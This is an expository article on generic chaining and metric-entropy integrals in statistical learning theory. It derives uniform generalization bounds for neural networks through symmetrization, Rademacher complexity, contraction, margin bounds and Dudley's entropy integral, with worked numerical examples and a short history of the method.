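# Generic chaining and metric-entropy integrals for neural network generalization bounds

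## What a uniform generalization bound is

A uniform generalization bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. "Uniform" means that, with high probability, the limit holds simultaneously for every function the model could have learned. Neural networks can often memorize their training examples, in which case low training error is weak evidence of low error on new data. Chaining is a method from probability theory for proving uniform bounds. It approximates the set of possible functions at many levels of precision and adds up the error from each level. Generic chaining, developed by Michel Talagrand, is its sharpest form.

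### Training loss, test loss and the gap

Suppose a learner receives n examples z₁, …, zₙ. Each is an input together with its correct answer, and each is an independent draw from the same unknown distribution. A loss ℓ(f, z) between 0 and 1 measures how badly a function f does on the example z. For classification the simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training loss of f is its average over the sample, and the test loss is its expected value on a fresh draw:

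L̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f, zᵢ),  L(f) = E ℓ(f, z).

The generalization gap of f is the difference L(f) − L̂(f). (In everyday use "test loss" also means the average over a held-out set of examples, which is an estimate of L(f).)

Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025) gives the example of a health study in which researchers record measurements for each patient, such as blood pressure and whether the patient has diabetes, and want a rule that diagnoses new patients. Suppose a rule misdiagnoses 80 of the 1,000 patients in the study, so its training loss is 0.08. If it would misdiagnose 11% of the whole population, its test loss is 0.11 and its gap is 0.03. The researchers can't compute the test loss from the study, because it is an average over people they never met, so they want a bound.

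### Why one function at a time is not enough

If someone wrote the diagnostic rule down before the study began, the problem is easy. The 1,000 losses are then independent random numbers in [0, 1] with mean L(f), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded variables, gives

P(|L̂(f) − L(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for t gives t = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.043, so a rule with training loss 0.08 has a test loss of at most about 0.123, with probability at least 95%. The bound does not depend on the rule's complexity, so a network with a billion weights gets the same guarantee as a single threshold on blood sugar, provided its weights were fixed before the data were drawn. The same calculation justifies an ordinary held-out test set, because training ends before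 the test data are used.

The trained function f̂ depends on all n examples, so the losses ℓ(f̂, zᵢ) are no longer independent, and their expected value is no longer L(f̂). For example, a lookup table that stores every training patient's diagnosis has training loss 0 whatever its test loss. Using the sample only to pick the best of several fixed classifiers also causes a problem. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and 10,000 classifiers guess at random, independently of one another. Each has a test loss of exactly 0.5. On 1,000 examples, their training losses have a standard deviation of 0.016 around 0.5, and the lowest will be near 0.44. Its gap of 0.06 exceeds the 0.043 bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which still holds for each classifier chosen before seeing the sample.

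The repair is to ask for a statement about all 10,000 together. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Summing Hoeffding's inequality over a finite set F of functions, the course notes *Generalization* derive that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

|L(f) − L̂(f)| ≤ √((log |F| + log(2/δ)) / (2n)).

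For the 10,000 guessers the bound is 0.080, which is wide enough to cover the lucky one. The bound depends on the number of functions only through its logarithm, so going from one function to ten thousand slightly less than doubles it.

The set F is the hypothesis class, here usually all networks of a given shape whose weights obey stated limits. A uniform bound covers the trained function because that function belongs to F, regardless of the training algorithm, random seed, or stopping time. The class must be fixed before the data are seen, so one cannot train a network, measure its weights, and then define the class as all networks with weights no larger than those. The bound must also be wide enough for the worst function in the class, including functions that no sensible training run would reach.

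*Generalization* also shows how a uniform bound translates into a guarantee about learning. Let f̂ minimize the training loss over the class and f* the test loss. Then

L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L̂(f̂)] + [L̂(f̂) − L̂(f*)] + [L̂(f*) − L(f*)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because f̂ minimizes L̂. Each of the others is at most the largest |L(f) − L̂(f)| in the class, so L(f̂) is within twice that quantity of L(f*), the smallest loss in the class. Only the first bracket needs the uniform bound. Hoeffding's inequality alone bounds the third, because f* does not depend on the sample.

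### Nets, covering numbers and metric entropy

A class of networks with real-valued weights is infinite, so a bound that depends on log |F| is infinite too. Counting only the networks a computer can store makes the bound finite, but still too large to be useful. With p weights of 32 bits each, there are at most 2^(32p) networks, so log |F| is at most about 22p. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, the bound is about 15, while the loss cannot exceed 1. Such a bound is called vacuous, meaning that it is at least as large as the largest possible loss.

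The count is wasteful because huge numbers of those networks are almost the same function. A better measure of size counts functions only up to some precision. Given a distance on the class, a net at scale ε is a finite set of functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of one of them. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest such net, and the metric entropy is its logarithm, log N(ε). Vershynin interprets log N(ε) in base 2 as the number of bits needed to specify a member of the class to accuracy ε, up to a change of ε by a factor of two. Logarithms in this subject are usually natural, which changes only constants.

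In the easiest case, the interval [−1, 1], each point covers everything within ε on either side, a stretch of length 2ε. The interval has length 2, so at least 1/ε points are necessary, and placing the stretches end to end shows that 1/ε, rounded up, is enough. At ε = 0.1, the ten points −0.9, −0.7, …, 0.9 cover the interval. Balakrishnan and Xu (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, extend the count to the cube [−1, 1]^d. If the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate, the covering number is (1/ε)^d, up to rounding.

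For networks the more useful shape is the ball of radius 1 in p dimensions with ordinary Euclidean distance, since p weights with a limit on their overall size form such a ball after rescaling. Vershynin finds its covering number by comparing volumes. A ball of radius ε has ε^p times the volume of the unit ball, so at least (1/ε)^p of them are necessary. For the other direction, choose points in the unit ball one after another, each more than ε away from all the earlier ones, until no further point fits. The chosen points form a net, since any point farther than ε from all of them would have been a legitimate next choice. Now put a ball of radius ε/2 around each. These small balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Their number is therefore at most

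((1 + ε/2) / (ε/2))^p = (2/ε + 1)^p ≤ (3/ε)^p for ε ≤ 1.

So log N(ε) lies between p log(1/ε) and p log(3/ε). With p = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is between 2,303 and 3,401, and the net has at least 10^1000 points. The proof uses only the logarithm of the net's size, so the net never has to be built. This logarithm grows in proportion to the dimension and very slowly as ε shrinks. Halving ε adds 0.69p to the upper estimate.

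What a generalization bound requires, though, is a cover of functions, and the weights are only a way of getting one. The natural distance between two functions is the empirical L2 distance, the root mean square difference between their values on the training sample:

d(f, g) = √((1/n) Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))²).

Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, may change the weight vector a lot, but this distance between the original and swapped networks is zero.

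### Sub-Gaussian increments

A net handles functions in groups, and for that to help, functions that are close together must have gaps that are close together. The formal version concerns a random process, which is just a family of random variables X_f, one for each function f in the class. A random variable is sub-Gaussian if large values are at least as rare for it as for a bell curve of some fixed width. The process has sub-Gaussian increments if the difference between its values at any two functions is sub-Gaussian with a width equal to their distance:

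P(|X_f − X_g| > u) ≤ 2 exp(−u² / (2d(f, g)²)) for every u > 0.

For two functions at distance 0.1, a difference above 0.3 has probability at most 2.2%. In *Majorizing Measures*, Talagrand (1996) states the condition without the 2 in the denominator, which affects only constants.

Generalization gaps multiplied by √n satisfy this condition, but with a crude distance, the largest difference between the two functions' losses on any possible example. Random signs give a finer distance. With the sample fixed and an independent fair sign σᵢ = ±1 attached to each example, let X_f = (1/√n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(f, zᵢ). Hoeffding's inequality then gives the increment condition with the empirical L2 distance between the losses, so two functions that disagree badly on a handful of examples still count as close.

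Chaining can give a much smaller bound than a plain union bound. Talagrand writes that the union bound "is a disaster" when the variables are nearly identical, because it counts each one as a separate chance of failure. *Fifty years ago, a theorem by Xavier Fernique* (2024) bounds the expected maximum of N sub-Gaussian variables of width 1 by √(2 log N) + 2/√(2 log N), which is 4.76 for N = 10,000. If all 10,000 functions lie within 0.01 of one reference function, the same estimate applied to their differences from it is a hundredth as large, or 0.048. Chaining uses this saving repeatedly. It approximates each function coarsely, then more and more finely, so the many functions in the fine nets enter only through short steps.

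### Where the method came from

Talagrand traces the chaining argument to Andrei Kolmogorov, as does MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kolmogorov's chaining method. Dudley's entropy integral*, which presents it using a sequence of finite subsets whose spacing halves at each step. In 1967 Richard Dudley proved that a Gaussian process (one whose variables are jointly normal) has continuous sample functions if a certain integral of its metric entropy is finite. Sources disagree on whether the matching bound on the expected supremum, the entropy integral, is also Dudley's. Guédon and Prochno (2024), in *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*, hold that Dudley had done all the essential mathematics without stating the result. Dudley credited Vladimir Sudakov, and told Koltchinskii, Nickl and Rigollet in *A Conversation with Dick Dudley* (2019) that he had edited Wikipedia to match. In 1974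 Xavier Fernique showed that for Gaussian processes with a certain symmetry the integral is finite whenever the expected supremum is. He conjectured that majorizing measures, which are probability distributions on the index set, would resolve the general case, though other probabilists thought the notion exotic. Talagrand proved the conjecture in 1985 and published the proof in 1987; according to *Majorizing Measures for the Optimizer* (2020), it was notoriously difficult. An elementary proof followed in 1992, and Talagrand (2001), in *Majorizing Measures Without Measures*, replaced the measures with sequences of partitions. This work became generic chaining, which Talagrand says in *Michel Talagrand's Abel Prize autobiography* takes ten minutes to learn but took him 15 years to see. Its central quantity, γ₂, matches the expected supremum of any Gaussian process up to constants.

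### The order of a derivation

To turn these pieces into a bound for networks, one first replaces the largest gap in the class with the supremum of a process with random signs, whose expected value is, up to scaling, the Rademacher complexity of the class. Chaining then connects every function to a single starting point through finer and finer nets and applies the increment condition to each link. The third step is to bound the covering number N(ε) for the networks in question, which is where most of the work specific to neural networks happens. Integrating over the scales then gives a single expression in the sample size n, the number of weights, and the limits on their size. The last step is to put in the figures for an actual network and its training set and check whether the bound is below 1.

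## Reducing the generalization gap to the supremum of a random process

The quantity to bound is the largest generalization gap in the class,

G = sup_f [L(f) − L̂(f)],

where sup, the supremum, means the maximum over all f in F, or the least upper bound if no single f attains it. G is a random number because the training loss L̂ depends on the sample. Nobody can compute it, since it involves the unknown test loss of infinitely many functions. The standard reduction first shows that G stays close to its expectation, then bounds the expectation by a quantity that depends only on the training sample and on coin flips. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, took this route for neural networks and for classifiers that vote.

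### The largest gap stays near its expectation

McDiarmid's inequality concerns a function g of n independent random inputs. If changing input i alone changes the value of g by at most cᵢ, then

P(g ≥ E g + t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σᵢ cᵢ²).

To apply it to G, replace one training example zᵢ with another, zᵢ′. The test loss of every f stays the same. The training loss moves by |ℓ(f, zᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ′)|/n, which is at most 1/n because losses lie between 0 and 1. If every gap in the class moves by at most 1/n, the largest one does too. So cᵢ = 1/n, the sum of squares is 1/n, and setting the right side equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

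G ≤ E G + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The added term is the same one Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single function fixed in advance. It doesn't depend on the class, whose size affects the bound only through E G. For the 10,000 random guessers on 1,000 examples, whose largest gap is near 0.06, McDiarmid's inequality with δ = 0.05 shows that the largest gap exceeds its expectation by at most 0.039 with probability at least 0.95. The 0.039 would be the same for ten billion guessers.

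### Symmetrization

E G still contains the test loss. To remove it, imagine a second sample z₁′, …, zₙ′ from the same distribution, known as a ghost sample because it exists only in the proof. Write L̂′(f) for the average loss on it. The expected value of L̂′(f) is L(f), so

E G = E sup_f E′[L̂′(f) − L̂(f)] ≤ E E′ sup_f [L̂′(f) − L̂(f)],

where E′ averages over the ghost sample. The inequality holds because choosing f after seeing the ghost sample can only give a larger difference than choosing one f for all ghost samples.

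The bracket on the right is (1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ(f, zᵢ′) − ℓ(f, zᵢ)]. Swapping zᵢ with zᵢ′ flips the sign of term i, and it leaves the expectation unchanged because the two examples are independent draws from one distribution. Every pattern of sign flips therefore gives the same expectation, and so does a random pattern of fair signs σ₁, …, σₙ:

E E′ sup_f [L̂′(f) − L̂(f)] = E sup_f (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ [ℓ(f, zᵢ′) − ℓ(f, zᵢ)].

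The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. Splitting the bracket this way produces two pieces with equal expectations, since −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ. The result is

E G ≤ 2 E R̂,  R̂ = E_σ sup_f (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(f, zᵢ).

R̂ is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the losses, and its expectation E R̂ is the Rademacher complexity. R̂ measures how closely the best function in the class can match its losses on the training examples to fair random signs, called Rademacher variables.

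A class with one function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. For the class containing only the constant functions −1 and 1, Wu (2021), in *Uniform bounds and empirical processes*, computes a value that approaches √(2/(πn)), which is 0.0036 for n = 50,000. Now suppose the class can produce every pattern of 0–1 losses on the sample. For any signs, some function has loss 1 exactly where the sign is +1, so the supremum is the fraction of plus signs. This fraction averages 1/2, so R̂ = 1/2. The 2R̂ term in the bound is then 1, which makes the bound vacuous. This can happen with neural networks. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, point out that standard networks can fit any labels, and that an analysis based only on counting labellings cannot distinguish them from the collection of all functions.

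E R̂ is an average over samples, while a practitioner has one sample. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality closes the difference, since R̂ also moves by at most 1/n when one example changes. Let ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), so that each use fails with probability at most δ/2. Then

G ≤ E G + ε ≤ 2 E R̂ + ε ≤ 2(R̂ + ε) + ε = 2R̂ + 3ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class therefore satisfies

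L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2R̂ + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, log(2/δ) is 5.30, ε is 0.0073, and the last term, the confidence term, is 0.022. Lowering δ to 10⁻⁶ raises it only to 0.036. The confidence term is small for any training set of ordinary size, so whether the bound is useful depends on the complexity term. To guarantee a test loss of at most 10% at δ = 0.01 for a function with zero training loss, R̂ must be at most 0.039.

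The supremum of uncountably many random variables may not be a random variable, in which case its expectation is undefined. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2026), which checks the reduction in the proof assistant Lean, avoids this problem by assuming that the functions are bounded and vary continuously with their parameters, and that the parameter space has a countable dense subset. The supremum over that subset then equals the full supremum. Networks with continuous activations and a continuous bounded loss meet these conditions. The theorem bounds the absolute value of the generalization gap, so it also puts an absolute value inside the Rademacher complexity. The *Deep learning theory lecture notes* argue for leaving it out, partly because a class with a single function can otherwise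 have positive complexity.

### Contraction

R̂ involves losses, but it is easier to analyse the network's outputs. Suppose that the loss on example i is φᵢ(f(xᵢ)), where f(xᵢ) is a single real output and φᵢ is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing its input by a changes its value by at most K·a. The contraction lemma states that

R̂(losses) ≤ K · R̂(outputs).

The proof replaces one loss at a time. Fix all the signs except σ₁, and let A(f) be the signed sum of the other terms. Averaging over σ₁ = ±1 gives

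½ sup_{f,g} [φ₁(f(x₁)) − φ₁(g(x₁)) + A(f) + A(g)],

because f is free to be the best choice for σ₁ = +1 and g the best choice for σ₁ = −1. The difference of the two φ₁ values is at most K|f(x₁) − g(x₁)|. Exchanging f and g changes nothing else in the expression, so the absolute value is unnecessary, and what remains is the same average with K·f(x₁) in place of φ₁(f(x₁)). Repeating this for the other n − 1 examples proves the lemma. In the version with absolute values that Koltchinskii and Panchenko use, the lemma costs an extra factor of 2.

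The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), has Lipschitz constant K = 1. It is unbounded, so one must also bound the network's outputs, and the confidence term grows in proportion to the range of the loss.

### Margins and the ramp loss

The 0–1 loss has no Lipschitz constant, since an arbitrarily small change in a network's scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Margin bounds replace it with a continuous loss that is at least as large. The margin of a network on an example is its score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. For γ > 0, the ramp loss is 1 when the margin is at most 0, 0 when the margin is at least γ, and 1 − margin/γ in between. If a network gives "cat" a score of 3.1 and "dog" a score of 2.4 on a picture of a cat, the margin is 0.7. The classification is correct, but the ramp loss is 0.3 when γ = 1. It is 0 when γ = 0.5.

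The ramp loss lies in [0, 1], so the bound above applies to it. Its expectation is at least the probability of a wrong classification. Bartlett and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every network in the class,

Pr[error] ≤ L̂_γ(f) + 2R̂_γ + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here L̂_γ(f) is the average ramp loss on the training set, which is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ, and R̂_γ is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses. (Their lemma prints log(1/δ), but the proof gives log(2/δ).)

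With two classes and a single output, the ramp loss is 1/γ-Lipschitz, and contraction gives R̂_γ ≤ R̂(outputs)/γ. Raising γ shrinks this term but counts more training examples as partly wrong. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 does not help, because it multiplies the margins and the complexity of the outputs by the same factor. Margins therefore mean little unless compared with the size of the weights. When Bartlett and colleagues trained the image classifier AlexNet on the CIFAR-10 dataset with true labels and with random ones, the raw margins looked similar. After they divided the margins by a measure of the network's complexity and the size of the inputs, the random labels appeared to be the harder problem.

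With k classes, the ramp loss depends on k scores, and the contraction lemma above handles only one. Earlier work treated each score separately, which introduced a factor of √k, about 32 for 1,000 classes. Bartlett and colleagues avoid this factor by covering the losses directly. If no score changes by more than a, the correct class's score falls by at most a and the highest other score rises by at most a, so the margin is 2-Lipschitz and the ramp loss is 2/γ-Lipschitz. If two networks' score vectors differ by at most ε in root mean square over the sample, their ramp losses differ by at most 2ε/γ in the empirical L2 distance. An ε-net for the scores therefore gives a 2ε/γ-net of the same size for the losses.

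The contraction argument immediately improved bounds for neural networks. An earlier bound by Peter Bartlett depended on the margin γ as 1/γ^l for a network with l layers, and Koltchinskii and Panchenko reduced this factor to 1/γ. With five layers and γ = 0.1, it drops from 100,000 to 10.

They also proved that 1/γ cannot in general be replaced by a factor that grows more slowly as γ shrinks. Their example is an infinite class in which classifier k outputs a fair random sign times 1/√(2 log(k + 1)). Every classifier is wrong half of the time, yet the complexity of the class is only of order 1/√n because the outputs shrink as k grows. It takes about 2ⁿ classifiers before one is right on all n training examples by luck, and its margins are about 0.85/√n. The ratio of complexity to margin therefore does not shrink as n grows, and the bound correctly stays large. With 1/√γ in place of 1/γ, the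 complexity term would go to zero even though the classifier is wrong half of the time.

### Choosing the margin and the norm limits after training

The margin bound holds for a γ chosen before the data are seen. In practice, one wants to train first and then pick the γ that gives the smallest bound. To allow this, one proves the bound for each γ in a grid and applies a union bound over the grid.

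Koltchinskii and Panchenko use the grid 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... They give the kth value a failure probability proportional to 1/k², so the total stays finite over the infinite grid. A γ between two grid points rounds down to the lower one, which at most doubles 1/γ. The smaller failure probabilities add a term of at most √(log log₂(2/γ)/n), which is 0.007 for γ = 0.001 and n = 50,000. The doubling loosens the bound more, but a finer grid brings that factor arbitrarily close to 1 with a slightly larger logarithmic term.

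The same technique solves the problem of defining the class by the size of the trained weights. One fixes in advance a nested family of classes with increasing norm limits, divides the failure probability δ among them, and after training uses the smallest class that contains the network. For deep networks, this can loosen the bound substantially. Bartlett and colleagues take the union over the margin, the total size of the inputs, and two norms for each of the L layers, one of which is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. They use steps of 1/L for the layer norms. A value at step k receives a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the failure probability, and these shares add up to 1.

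For ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2 and a second norm of 100, inputs of length 1, γ = 1, and the same n and δ as before, the quantity under the square root rises from log(2/δ) = 5.3 to about 228, of which the layer norms contribute 200. The confidence term rises from 0.022 to 0.143. A coarser grid would reduce the confidence term but increase the complexity term in their bound, which grows with the product of the spectral norms. If the grid doubled at each step, rounding up could multiply that product by as much as 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With steps of 0.1, a norm of 2 rounds up to at most 2.1, and the product grows by a factor of at most 1.63.

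### The signed process has sub-Gaussian increments

What remains is to bound R̂ for a class of networks. Fix the sample and take the signed process X_f = (1/√n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(f, zᵢ) again, where ℓ is now the ramp loss or any other loss between 0 and 1. Then

R̂ = (1/√n) E_σ sup_f X_f.

For two functions f and g, the difference X_f − X_g equals Σᵢ σᵢaᵢ with aᵢ = (ℓ(f, zᵢ) − ℓ(g, zᵢ))/√n. The sum of the aᵢ² is d(f, g)², the squared empirical L2 distance between the losses. For any λ > 0, averaging over one sign gives

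E exp(λσᵢaᵢ) = ½(e^(λaᵢ) + e^(−λaᵢ)) ≤ exp(λ²aᵢ²/2),

which one can check by comparing the power series of the two sides term by term. The signs are independent, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations, and

E exp(λ(X_f − X_g)) ≤ exp(λ² d(f, g)²/2).

By Markov's inequality, the probability that X_f − X_g exceeds u is at most exp(−λu + λ²d(f, g)²/2). Choosing λ = u/d(f, g)² minimizes this bound, giving exp(−u²/(2d(f, g)²)). Adding the same bound for X_g − X_f gives the sub-Gaussian increment condition P(|X_f − X_g| > u) ≤ 2 exp(−u²/(2d(f, g)²)).

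Symmetrization adds a factor of 2 but allows this finer distance. Suppose the losses of two networks differ by 1 on 500 of 50,000 examples and agree on the rest. Their empirical L2 distance is √0.01 = 0.1. The width for the original gaps is the largest difference on any example, which here is 1, ten times the L2 distance.

Chaining requires only this condition on the process, so *AI4SLT* (2026), another Lean formalization, proves the entropy integral bound for sub-Gaussian processes in general. Chaining can also bound the upper tail of a supremum directly, but the reduction above needs only a bound on its expectation. Since each X_f has mean zero, E sup_f X_f equals E sup_f (X_f − X_g) for any fixed g, so it is enough to control differences from one starting function.

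## Deriving the entropy integral from a chain of nets

The reduction leaves one quantity to bound, the empirical Rademacher complexity

R̂ = E_σ sup_f (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ).

Here f(zᵢ) is the loss of f on example zᵢ, a number between 0 and 1. The bound depends on the class only through its covering numbers.

### Massart's lemma and the one-scale bound

A net replaces an infinite class with a finite one, so the starting point is a bound for finite sets. Let V be a finite set of functions whose root mean square value on the sample is at most r. Massart's lemma states that

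E_σ max_{v in V} (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ v(zᵢ) ≤ r √(2 log |V| / n).

To prove it, write X_v = (1/√n) Σᵢ σᵢ v(zᵢ). The calculation behind the sub-Gaussian increment condition, with the zero function in place of g, gives E exp(λX_v) ≤ exp(λ²r²/2) for every λ > 0. The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality), and a maximum of positive numbers is at most their sum, so

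exp(λ E max X_v) ≤ E exp(λ max X_v) ≤ Σ_v E exp(λX_v) ≤ |V| exp(λ²r²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E max X_v ≤ log |V|/λ + λr²/2. The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 log |V|)/r, where it equals r√(2 log |V|), and dividing by √n proves the lemma. For 10,000 functions with r = 1, this bounds the expected maximum of the X_v by 4.29, slightly better than the bound of 4.76 from the tail condition alone.

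For an infinite class, take a smallest net at scale ε and let π(f) be the net function nearest to f. Net functions with values outside [0, 1] can be clipped to that range without moving farther from any f, so all of them have root mean square value at most 1. Now split f into π(f) and the remainder f − π(f). Massart's lemma bounds the contribution of π(f). For the remainder, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no choice of signs can make (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(zᵢ) larger than the root mean square value of h, which for h = f − π(f) is at most ε. Together these give the one-scale bound, which Ma, Lin and Wang (2021), in *Machine Learning Theory*, state for the best choice of ε:

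R̂ ≤ ε + √(2 log N(ε) / n).

Suppose the loss depends on 100 weights in a ball of radius 1, and moving the weights by a distance u changes the loss by at most u on every example. A net for the weights is then also a net for the losses, so N(u) ≤ (3/u)^100. With n = 50,000, the bound is 0.217 at ε = 0.1, 0.161 at ε = 0.01 and 0.180 at ε = 0.001. The approximation error is large at ε = 0.1, while reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 adds so many functions to the net that the Massart term grows by more than the approximation error falls.

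### What a single net wastes

At ε = 0.001, nearly all of the 0.180 comes from the size of the net. Massart's lemma, like the union bound, is loose when many functions are almost identical. Two net functions at distance 0.002 have signed averages that typically differ by about 0.002/√n, or 0.00001, yet the lemma counts each of them in full, with r = 1.

The ε term is also loose. For one fixed remainder h of size ε, the signed average has a standard deviation of at most ε/√n, or about ε/224 when n = 50,000. The bound uses ε because the supremum over f is taken after the signs are drawn, and some remainder might match them perfectly. Ma and colleagues point out that this is rarely close to the truth. Their remedy is chaining, which covers the remainders with a finer net and repeats the process.

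### Chaining through many nets

Take the scales εⱼ = 2⁻ʲ for j = 0, 1, …, m, each half the one before. Let Tⱼ be a smallest net at scale εⱼ, and let πⱼ(f) be the function in Tⱼ nearest to f. At scale 1 the zero function is a net by itself, because losses lie between 0 and 1. So T₀ = {0} and π₀(f) = 0 for every f. Then

f = Σⱼ₌₁ᵐ [πⱼ(f) − πⱼ₋₁(f)] + [f − π_m(f)],

because every intermediate term appears once with each sign and cancels. This is a telescoping sum. Each bracket πⱼ(f) − πⱼ₋₁(f) is a link in a chain that leads from the zero function to f.

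The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema (generic chaining gains its advantage by not taking this step), so

R̂ ≤ Σⱼ₌₁ᵐ E_σ sup_f (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ [πⱼ(f) − πⱼ₋₁(f)](zᵢ) + E_σ sup_f (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ [f − π_m(f)](zᵢ).

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the last term is at most ε_m. For the links at level j, two facts are enough:

- There are finitely many of them, even though the class is infinite. A link is determined by its two endpoints, so there are at most N(εⱼ)·N(εⱼ₋₁) links, which is at most N(εⱼ)² because a finer net needs at least as many functions.
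- They are short. Both endpoints are close to f, so by the triangle inequality the length of a link is at most εⱼ + εⱼ₋₁ = 3εⱼ.

Massart's lemma with r = 3εⱼ and at most N(εⱼ)² functions bounds the contribution of level j by

3εⱼ √(2 · 2 log N(εⱼ) / n) = 6εⱼ √(log N(εⱼ) / n).

Adding up the levels gives

R̂ ≤ ε_m + (6/√n) Σⱼ₌₁ᵐ εⱼ √log N(εⱼ).

This sum is already a usable bound. To turn it into an integral, note that the interval from εⱼ₊₁ to εⱼ has length εⱼ/2. On that interval √log N(u) is at least √log N(εⱼ), since covering numbers do not increase as the scale grows. Therefore εⱼ √log N(εⱼ) is at most twice the integral of √log N(u) over the interval, and

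R̂ ≤ ε_m + (12/√n) ∫ √log N(u) du, with u running from ε_{m+1} to 1/2.

It remains to choose m. Given a cut-off a of at most 1/4, let m be the largest number for which ε_{m+1} ≥ a. Then ε_{m+2} < a, so ε_m = 4ε_{m+2} < 4a. Replacing ε_m by 4a, extending the integral down to a, and raising its upper limit to 1 can only increase the right side. If a is above 1/4, then 4a exceeds 1 and the bound holds trivially. The result is Dudley's entropy integral in the form used from here on:

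R̂ ≤ inf over a > 0 of [4a + (12/√n) ∫ₐ¹ √log N(u) du].

In their appendix, Bartlett and colleagues follow the same steps but do not divide distances by √n, so their integral runs up to √n. Their two terms are 4α/√n and 12/n times the integral. Substituting α = a√n recovers the form above. Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, drops the restriction to values in [0, 1] and starts the chain at the largest root mean square value in the class instead of at 1.

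The bound still holds if we replace N(u) with a larger number, since that only increases the integral. We can therefore use the size of a net that approximates every function to within u on every example, because such a net is also a u-net in root mean square distance. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) uses this stricter kind of net throughout.

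The following table shows the contributions for the class with 100 weights and n = 50,000, using N(u) ≤ (3/u)^100.

| Scale of net | log N(εⱼ), at most | Longest link | Contribution to the bound on R̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 179 | 1.5 | 0.180 |
| 1/4 | 248 | 0.75 | 0.106 |
| 1/8 | 318 | 0.375 | 0.060 |
| 1/16 | 387 | 0.19 | 0.033 |
| 1/1024 | 803 | 0.003 | 0.0007 |

The net at scale 1/1024 is estimated to contain up to about 10^349 functions. A net of that size contributes 0.179 to the one-scale bound but only 0.0007 to the chain, because its functions enter the chain only through links of length 0.003. Most of the chain's total comes from the coarse scales, where the nets are small but the links are long. The ten levels and the remainder add up to 0.417, which for this class is more than the 0.161 from one well-chosen net.

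### Where the constants 4 and 12 come from

The 12 is the product 3 · √2 · √2 · 2. The 3 comes from the triangle inequality, one √2 from Massart's lemma, the other √2 from counting pairs of endpoints, and the 2 from comparing the sum with the integral. The 4 is 2 · 2, where one factor of 2 arises because the integral extends to half the scale of the last net, and the other because a can fall anywhere between two neighbouring scales.

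These constants depend on the details of the proof. *AI4SLT* chooses each coarser point in the chain to be the one nearest to the next finer point, instead of the one nearest to f. If the finer point belongs to the class, the coarser net has a function within εⱼ₋₁ = 2εⱼ of it, so the link has length at most 2εⱼ instead of 3εⱼ. The finer endpoint also determines the coarser one, so there are at most N(εⱼ) links instead of N(εⱼ)². Together, these changes reduce the constant from 12 to 2 · √2 · 2 = 4√2, or about 5.7.

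However, every net must then consist of members of the class, and such nets can be larger. One can move any net into the class by replacing each of its functions with a nearby member, but this doubles the scale. The same factor of 2 appears when comparing a set B with a subset A. If nets must come from the set itself, A can have a larger covering number than B, and *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) uses the weaker inequality N_ε(A) ≤ N_{ε/2}(B). The theorem in *AI4SLT* allows nets from outside the class and includes the doubling in its constant, which is therefore 12√2, about 17, despite the shorter links.

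*Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) has the constant 10 instead of 12. Its proof in effect uses a link length of √6·εⱼ, about 2.45εⱼ, which is shorter than the triangle inequality guarantees for points chosen nearest to f. The 10 is still valid for nets made of members of the class, because the bound holds there with the smaller constant 4√2. Halving the constant can lower a bound from 0.8 to 0.4 on a loss that cannot exceed 1, so these details matter when the bound is evaluated numerically.

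### Why the integral needs a cut-off

For the ball of 100 weights, log N(u) grows only like 100 log(3/u) as u shrinks. Its square root has a finite integral down to zero (for example, ∫₀¹ √log(1/u) du = √π/2 ≈ 0.886), so we can let a go to 0, which removes the 4a term.

Other estimates grow much faster. If the best available estimate is log N(u) ≤ (C/u)^q for some constant C, its square root, (C/u)^(q/2), has a finite integral near zero only if q < 2. The matrix nets of Bartlett and colleagues approximate a weight matrix by an average of k simple matrices, and the required k grows like 1/u². That gives q = 2, so the integral from a to 1 is C log(1/a), which goes to infinity as a goes to zero. Ma and colleagues also state Dudley's bound without a cut-off, with the integral running from 0 to infinity. With this estimate, that version gives an infinite bound.

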